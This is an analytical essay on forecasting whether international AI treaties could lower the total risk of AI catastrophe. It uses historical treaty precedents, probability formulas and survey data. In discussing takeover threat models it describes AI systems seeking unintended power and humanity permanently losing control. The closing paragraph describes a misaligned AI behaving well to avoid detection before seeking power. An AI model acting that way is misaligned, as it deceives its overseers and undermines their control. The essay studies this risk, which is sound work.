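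The 1986 Chernobyl disaster is the clearest example of an accident that led to binding law. Within five months, states had adopted one convention that requires governments to warn others of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross borders, and another on emergency assistance. Neither limited the number or type of reactors a country could build. The equivalent for AI would be a binding version of the alert channel that the United States and China have already promised each other.

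The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules, including the Basel III standards for how much capital banks must hold. But governments apply these standards through national law, and Basel III is not binding under international law. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed of the response partly to all the major economies being in trouble at once and everyone understanding how the trouble spread. Both conditions may be missing after an AI accident. If an American model paralysed ports in China, the two governments would have suffered very different losses and might not agree on the cause for months.

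In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost around $8 billion. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a plan. They also credit the attack with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, but a UN expert group had already written those norms in 2015. COVID-19 killed many millions of people, and most governments responded separately. States adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the US.

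The 1963 test ban fits the argument better. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, stress that the US and the Soviet Union negotiated it only months after the Cuban missile crisis. But the crisis came after years of talks had already resolved most of the disagreements. Leaders also dropped the hardest part, a ban on underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on the inspections it would have required. Physics Today's *Limited test ban treaty signed* (2015) instead attributes the treaty to public anger over radioactive fallout.

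Some crises led to weak agreements or none. After the gas attacks of the First World War, states banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that several states reserved the right to retaliate with such weapons. The protocol also allowed states to keep making them. After Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed. States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without a disaster to prompt them.

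Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three case studies from crises, so the paper can't show how often a crisis leads to a treaty, or how often governments reach one without a crisis. None of the three produced a binding international limit on a technology. After a serious AI accident, forecasters should substantially raise their estimate of the chance of an alert or reporting duty, but raise their estimate for a strong regime much less.

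Preparation might improve those odds. The paper recommends that governments draft treaty texts in advance, agree on red lines and give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Chatham House suggests that drafters could leave the difficult questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until the treaty is being approved and brought into force. That would make drafting easier, but treaties often stall at that stage. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. According to a reference article by EBSCO, it was still not in force in August 2026 because nine required ratifications were missing, including that of Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

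### Is any past technology a fair comparison?

A sceptic can reject the whole table as a guide to AI. Nuclear weapons belong to governments, have few peaceful uses, and leave traces that instruments can detect from another continent. Private companies build frontier AI and sell it to everyone from banks to schools. A government that stops at an agreed limit on AI might give up both a decisive military advantage and a large share of its economic growth, a combination that no earlier treaty required.

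Negotiators have dealt with some of these differences before. Private companies made the gases that the Montreal Protocol phased out and run most of the factories that chemical weapons inspectors visit. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with materials that have peaceful uses by banning types and quantities that those uses can't justify. A limit on training computation is a similar rule that is easier to measure.

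Other differences could make an AI treaty more likely than the table suggests. Two countries dominate frontier AI, so fewer governments have to agree than for chemical weapons. Inspectors could also count chips, as the MIRI draft proposes, without examining anyone's models.

The most serious difference between AI and the subjects of earlier treaties is how fast AI changes. At the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI draft cites, a cap on computation would become more than 150 times looser over 4.6 years, the median length of a negotiation. Negotiators can provide for regular revisions, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol have revised it several times, but the US and China would have to keep agreeing to them.

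Even a forecaster who thinks AI is unlike anything before needs a starting point, and the alternative to the treaty record is usually intuition. It makes more sense to start with the table and adjust for each difference, stating the direction and rough size of each adjustment so that others can dispute it. For example, a forecaster might double the 38% because only two countries have to agree, then divide by four because both expect to win the race, and arrive at 19%.

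### Whether treaties change what states do

The broadest study of whether treaties work, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), combined the results of 224 earlier studies. It found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. In the other fields, which included security and the environment, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results.

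High compliance can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often keep their promises because they promised little beyond what they would have done anyway. By that reasoning, even perfect compliance with the G20's AI principles would be little evidence that the principles had changed what states do.

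Several treaties in the table did change behaviour. EBSCO credits the 1963 test ban with a substantial fall in radioactive contamination and the illnesses linked to it, and Physics Today mentions only one or two violations. But the US and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and their arsenals grew. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty may have had some influence even without entering into force, since the US, Russia and China announced no nuclear test explosions between its signing and the end of 2025. Each also had other reasons not to test, including how the others would respond.

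The conventions on biological and chemical weapons give the most useful comparison, because only the chemical one has inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention, ratified it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for more than fifteen years. Under the chemical convention, inspectors had confirmed by July 2023 that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed, although the US, Russia and Libya had missed the 2012 deadline.

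Inspectors don't catch every violation. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports a 2024 resolution that condemned the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the UK. Inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities in Syria, but they could not accept Syria's declaration as complete. An AI treaty without inspections could be ready years earlier, as the Biological Weapons Convention was, but a government could cheat on it, as the Soviet Union did on that convention.

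## What the estimates imply for the total risk across many routes

The chance of a strong regime, as forecasters currently estimate it, lowers the total risk of an AI catastrophe only slightly. In an invented example with five separate routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the total risk is 41%. A 9% chance of a regime that nearly closes all five routes lowers the total to 38%, and even a 35% chance leaves it at 30%. Someone can therefore expect a catastrophe without being sure that a treaty will fail, and news that makes a treaty somewhat less likely shouldn't change the total by much.

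### Chains and lists

Some arguments about AI risk describe a chain of steps that must all happen before a catastrophe does. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, covers a single route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that their developers never meant them to have. It divides this route into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

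| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
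| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives about 5%. Low and high guesses for those steps give totals from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that skip a step, and by May 2022 had raised the estimate to more than 10%.

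Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps can make the total too low, for two well-known reasons. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may assign too low a probability to the later ones. They also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument from six steps to three and again got about 5%, but he conceded that this was a weak test because he had already thought in six steps.

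In a disjunctive argument, by contrast, any one of several failures is enough for catastrophe. One proponent, who puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% even without counting misuse, lists several things that must all go right for humanity to survive. At least one leading developer needs a workable plan for using AI to make the world safer, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers need to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The developer's staff must then distinguish real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs and keep their methods from leaking.

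The same proponent admits that the items on the list are correlated, since a civilisation that handles one of them well will probably handle others well too. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to get everything right, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however long the list becomes. A critic pointed out that the list also depends on the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith gives the closest equivalent in his own estimate, the fifth step, a probability of only 40%.

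The choice between chains and lists came up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. One concerned participant summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and their own as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

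Both can be right, because each route to catastrophe is a chain of steps, and the total risk is the chance that at least one chain is completed. Carlsmith's 5% covers only one route, since it leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves. A single step can also happen in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because several advantages, such as speed, would each be enough. Having several such advantages makes that step more likely but doesn't add a route.

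Dividing the risk into a list of routes also biases the total upward. If someone splits one of five 10% routes into two and gives each half 10%, the total rises from 41% to 47% without any new evidence.

### Adding a regime to the sum

If routes to catastrophe are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − ∏(1 − r), where r is the probability of each route and ∏ means the bracketed terms are multiplied together. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 10% chance: loss of control, an engineered pandemic, a war over AI, a permanent seizure of power, and a collapse of infrastructure after cyberattacks. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the total risk is 41%.

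A strong regime would be a common defeater, because it could weaken every route at once. If *c* is the probability of such a regime, *R0* the total risk without it and *R1* the total risk with it, then:

total = (1 − *c*) × *R0* + *c* × *R1*

If the regime cuts the risk of each route from 10% to 2%, *R1* is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The table shows the total risk for several values of *c*, most of them taken from Metaculus forecasts.

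| *c* | Forecast with this percentage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 41.0% |
| 5% | US–China treaty limiting AGI signed before 2030 (June 2026) | 39.4% |
| 9% | US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 (June 2026) | 38.1% |
| 26% | AI treaty signed by the US and China by 2030 (August 2025) | 32.8% |
| 35% | The same treaty (January 2025) | 30.0% |
| 100% | – | 9.6% |

None of these forecasts directly estimates *c*. The treaty questions on Metaculus require less than a strong regime, so their probabilities overstate the chance of one by the same date. The 5% forecast comes closest, but it covers only the signing of an agreement.

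The fall from 35% to 26% happened in the months around the Paris summit. Even if the summit caused all of it, and both numbers can be used as estimates of *c*, the total risk rises only from 30.0% to 32.8%. Each percentage point of *c* changes the total by about 0.3 points in this example. To halve the total, *c* would have to reach about 65%.

If researchers found a way to rule out engineered pandemics completely, the total risk would fall by nearly seven points, leaving 34% from the other four routes. A 21% chance of the regime would bring the same reduction. Nobody has such a solution for pandemics, but a treaty isn't automatically the best use of effort just because it would affect every route.

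The assumption that a regime would cut each route to 2% is also optimistic, given how often earlier treaties failed to achieve their aims. If the regime only halved each route, *R1* would be 23%, and a 9% chance of such a regime would reduce the total from 41% to 39%. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI systems, so some misuse would remain possible. They also concede that the agreement could lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, though they think that risk is lower than on the current path.

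A regime might even increase the risk from one route. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between measures that increase control over AI and measures that distribute it more widely. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties may help against terrorists, but fear of concentrated power is a reason to make them more widely available. If the regime doubled the chance of a permanent seizure of power to 20% while cutting the other four routes to 2% each, *R1* would be 26% instead of 9.6%. With *c* at 9%, the total would be 39.6%, which is hardly different from the total with no chance of a regime.

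The formula also doesn't define a catastrophe, so any estimate of the total risk needs a definition and a date. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive wars, misuse and economic collapse caused by AI, and they fear AI systems that take power permanently more than any of these. Adding all of these risks together mixes events that humanity would probably survive with a permanent loss of power. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, well above their 20% for an existential catastrophe. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups almost agreed, at 40% and 30%.

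### Real forecasts of all three numbers

Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants how likely various events were by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be by 2100 if each event happened. From each participant's answers, they then calculated the implied likelihood of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Two of the events involve international agreement, so the answers about them give real, though very rough, values for *c*, *R1* and *R0*.

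| Event by 2030 | Group | *c* | *R1* | *R0* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause in AI development for at least six months | Concerned | 5% | 9% | 21.75% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | Concerned | 25% | 17% | 22.22% |
| | Sceptics | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The safety body would need a budget above $20 million and a focus on promoting safety standards, but not the power to stop anyone. Organisations that work on alignment would also have to think the body understood existential risk.

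For the concerned group, the formula gives 0.95 × 21.75% + 0.05 × 9%, or 21.1%. A pause would more than halve the risk, but the group gave it a 5% chance, so including it lowers the total by only 0.6 points. The safety body would help much less, but the group thought it five times as likely, so including it lowers the total by 1.3 points. People who care about total risk should probably pay more attention to weaker agreements than they usually do, because an agreement's likelihood can matter more than its strength.

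These are medians from 11 people per group, who spent about ten minutes on each question, and the three medians in any one row may come from three different people. The gap between *R0* and *R1* also doesn't measure the effect of an agreement. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a new regulation might reduce risk, but its existence would also suggest that AI has become alarming enough for governments to act.

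The formula gives the correct total risk whatever the reason for the gap between *R0* and *R1*. But a campaigner who wants to know how much another percentage point of *c* would lower that risk needs the causal effect of the agreement, which these participants didn't estimate.

The sceptics saw so little risk that a treaty could barely reduce it. They thought a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.09%, so even a large revision to the chance of a treaty would hardly change their estimate of the total risk.

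### Estimates that already include a treaty

Many published estimates of AI risk already allow for the possibility that governments will cooperate. Lowering them further to account for a possible treaty would count that possibility twice.

Carlsmith's 5%, for example, already accounts for the possibility of international coordination. Carlsmith gave the fourth step a probability as high as 65% partly out of pessimism about such coordination, drawing a comparison with climate change, but went no higher partly because people might respond adequately to earlier failures. The 40% for the next step allows for the world to "get its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage. The report also mentions international agreements and global bans as possible responses to frightening accidents. Multiplying the 5% by the chance that no treaty appears would therefore count the possibility of coordination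 twice.

The invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecaster gives each route a 10% chance, having already allowed for a 26% chance of a regime, and expects 2% per route under the regime. Each route then has a 12.8% chance without a regime, because 74% of 12.8% plus 26% of 2% makes 10%. The correct total is 39%. Someone who assumes that the 10% applies only without a regime, and discounts for the regime again, gets 33%.

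Other arguments do leave the treaty out. One version of the case for ruin is that early AI systems will become able to kill everyone "absent alignment breakthroughs or global coordination breakthroughs". A probability for that claim is an *R0*, so it needs to be reduced to account for the chance of an agreement.

It's usually hard to tell which kind of number one has. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), the popular name for someone's personal probability of an AI catastrophe. Each figure reflects that person's views on questions such as how soon advanced AI will arrive, how difficult alignment is and how well governments will cope. It is safest to assume that a published P(doom) already includes some chance of a treaty, though the person may not have considered that chance carefully.

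Some forecasters don't consider policy until someone asks about it. Six of the 11 concerned participants in the Rosenberg study lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six gave the response of policymakers or the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, and another went from 21% to 18%, explaining that measures society might take to prevent a catastrophe hadn't really been part of the original model. Reducing that second person's estimate to account for a possible treaty would have been right in April but wrong by the end of May, because the revised estimate already included society's response.

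A simple test would be to ask forecasters how their estimate of catastrophic risk would change if they learned that no agreement was possible. If it would go up, their original estimate already accounts for the chance of an agreement.

Routes can also be counted twice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. He reached it by combining failures of the AI itself with failures of people, organisations and states. Anyone who treats that range as the risk from misaligned AI alone, and then adds the risks from misuse and war, counts those two risks twice.

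### Routes that share a cause

The formula for independent routes works only if the probabilities all apply to the same state of the world. Suppose a strong regime has a 50% chance of existing and would remove the risk from all five routes, each of which otherwise has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each route then has a 10% chance on average, and multiplying as before gives a total of 41%. But the true total is 34%, half of the 67% that five 20% routes produce.

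The difference comes from how often catastrophes overlap in the same world. Of a hundred hypothetical worlds, the fifty with a regime are all safe. The other fifty are so dangerous that many would suffer a catastrophe by two or three routes, but each world counts only once toward the total. Spreading the same risks evenly over all hundred worlds would reduce this overlap, so more worlds would have a catastrophe.

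At realistic values of *c* the error is small, because an unlikely treaty can't create much correlation between routes. In the main example, with 10% per route before a regime and 2% after, multiplying the averages overstates the total by one percentage point when *c* is 26%, and by less than half a point when it is 9%.

Other shared causes may matter more. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would raise the risk of great-power war, of losing control over AI and of damage to liberal democracy. It derives this from the same assumptions that make people want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If this is right, a race would make three routes that look separate on a list more likely together.

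Suppose a race has a 50% chance of happening, and each of the five routes has an 18% chance with a race and a 2% chance without one. The average is again 10% per route. The total risk is 63% with a race and 10% without, or 36% overall, which is five points lower than the standard formula gives. The lower figure offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the race has already started, because for them the total is 63%.

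The concerned participants in the Rosenberg study saw a similar connection. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% if major powers went to war for at least a year before 2030, and at 19% if they didn't. A war over any issue counted. Such a war would probably make developers hurry and governments stop cooperating, or it might just be a sign that the world was already in worse shape.

Uncertainty about AI itself can also make the risks from different routes correlated. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a split among experts over whether AI is a tool that people can control or an agent that they can't. A forecaster who is unsure which view is right should expect several risks to be low together or high together. Giving each route a middling probability and multiplying would ignore that correlation.

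When a measure raises the risk from one route and lowers it from another, the error reverses and the calculated total is too low. Suppose stricter control and wider distribution of AI are equally likely. Under control, the chance of a dictatorship is 20% and the chance of terrorism is zero. Under distribution, those figures are swapped. Each route then averages 10%, and multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives a total risk of 19%. The real total is 20%, because there is a 20% risk from one route or the other in either case.

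### Whether an agreement would come first

A regime can lower the risk only if it starts before the systems it is meant to prevent are built. The 9% forecast from June 2026 covers the period until the end of 2028, but a catastrophe could come earlier or decades later. Using 9% as *c* for the whole century would be too pessimistic about later years, though a treaty signed in 2040 would not help prevent a catastrophe in 2035.

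Converting both forecasts to hazard rates makes the two dates comparable. A 9% chance of an agreement between the start of June 2026 and the end of 2028, a period of 2.58 years, corresponds to a rate of about 3.7% a year (−ln(0.91) ÷ 2.58 ≈ 0.037). The chance within a single year is slightly lower, at 3.6%, because the rate applies only while no agreement exists. For dangerous systems, the rate is 0.693 divided by the number of years until the median forecast of their arrival, so a median six years away gives 11.6% a year. If both rates stay constant and the two events are independent, the chance that the agreement comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 11.6), or 24%.

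The table repeats this calculation for three medians. The last column uses the 5% forecast for a signed treaty limiting AGI before 2030, which implies a rate of about 1.4% a year.

| Median arrival of dangerous systems | Any US–China limit comes first | AGI-limiting treaty comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (2028) | 10% | 4% |
| 6 years (2032) | 24% | 11% |
| 24 years (2050) | 56% | 33% |

If *c* is taken from the middle column, the invented total is 38%, 33% or 23%. The disagreement about when AI becomes dangerous therefore changes *c* much more than the events around the Paris summit did.

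Published timelines cover this whole range. Kokotajlo gives an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, which is close to the first row. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research, as of 2025, run from 2028 to 2033, so the first two rows cover most of that range. Automated research isn't itself a catastrophe, but Scher and colleagues expect it could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and their agreement is meant to stop development before that point.

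An even earlier date comes from a conditional Metaculus question about when AI systems will be able to develop AI software. The median from 12 forecasters was July 2028 if the US restricted computing power before 2026, and April 2027 if it didn't. The US imposed no such restriction, so the April 2027 date applies. If AI became dangerous on that schedule, a US–China limit would come first in only about 4% of cases. But the group of forecasters is tiny, and a system that can write AI software isn't necessarily dangerous. The forecasters also expected a US restriction to delay such systems by only about 15 months, so some limits may only postpone the risk.

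Longer timelines come mostly from older work. In 2023 the concerned participants in the Rosenberg study gave 2045 as the median year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. An agreement would have about an even chance of coming by then. The sceptics' median was 2450, which would leave more than four centuries to reach one. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the relevant systems would be feasible by 2070, which implies a median around 2053 if the yearly chance is constant from 2021. Both sources predate several years of rapid progress, so the third row of the table deserves less weight than the first two.

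### Why constant rates are crude

A constant rate leaves out the time that negotiations take. If no agreement is possible for the first three years and the 3.7% rate applies only after that, the chance that the agreement comes first drops from 10% to 3% with a two-year median, from 24% to 17% with a six-year median, and from 56% to 51% with a 24-year median. The proportional drop is largest when AI advances quickly.

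The constant rate for dangerous AI is also odd. With a median of two years, it implies a 29% chance that such systems arrive within a year and a 25% chance that they take more than four years. Few forecasters expect quite that pattern. But the shape of the distribution matters less than the median. If dangerous systems arrived exactly two, six or 24 years from now, the agreement would come first in 7%, 20% or 58% of cases respectively, not far from the original figures.

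Even an agreement that comes before dangerous systems do may come too late to reduce the risk as much as hoped. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI chips will spread, supply chains will become harder to control and AI will speed up its own development. These changes would make an agreement harder to verify. In the formula, *R1* would rise with each year of delay, so an agreement that arrives just before dangerous systems do might cut the risk from each route to 6% or 8% instead of 2%.

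Long-range forecasts may also overstate the chance of a treaty. The Economics of p(doom) repeats a warning that Metaculus users can safely predict humanity's survival, because "points won't matter if everybody dies". Treaty questions that run to 2040 or 2050 have the same problem. People may give the probability of a treaty assuming that humanity survives that long, and for someone who expects a high risk, this number could be well above the true *c*.

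### Warning events

A serious accident could raise the chance of an agreement, but it could also bring dangerous systems closer. Investors and generals might learn from it what AI can do, or each government might come to suspect that the other is ahead. If both rates doubled, the chance that the agreement comes first would stay the same, but whichever came first would tend to arrive sooner. The agreement becomes more likely to come first only if its rate rises by the larger factor. With a six-year median, its chance of coming first is 24%. That rises to 32% if the agreement's rate triples and the other doubles, and falls to 17% if the agreement's rate doubles and the other triples.

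Even people who have thought hard about AI risk gave inconsistent forecasts of how warning shots would affect it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about escalating warning shots, meaning two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. When participants later spent about an hour on a more rigorous version of the question, the median was 17% if it happened and still 23% if it didn't.

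The reversal could be due to chance in a small group or to the changed wording. It could also mean that people think first about how dangerous the AI must be, and only later about how governments might respond. The sceptics' estimate rose both times, from 0.10% to 0.32% in the quick forecast and to 1.3% in the longer one, presumably because such events would show that AI was far more dangerous than they had believed.

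Carlsmith suggests that if capabilities grow gradually, early failures may be harmful but containable, and each could serve as a warning that prompts recalls, new laws or international agreements. A very frightening failure might lead to global bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. The proponent of the disjunctive argument calls this wishful thinking and argues that governments did not become noticeably more competent after COVID-19, which was a warning about pandemics.

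Forecasters probably disagree most about how fast AI will improve. If it improves slowly, governments have time to learn from one accident before the next. If AI research becomes automated, the time between the first alarming failure and an uncontrollable one might be shorter than any treaty negotiation on record. There may also be no early failure to learn from. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well long after people start using it, because seeking power openly would risk detection. The chance of an agreement would then stay as low as it is today until an agreement could do little to stop the system.
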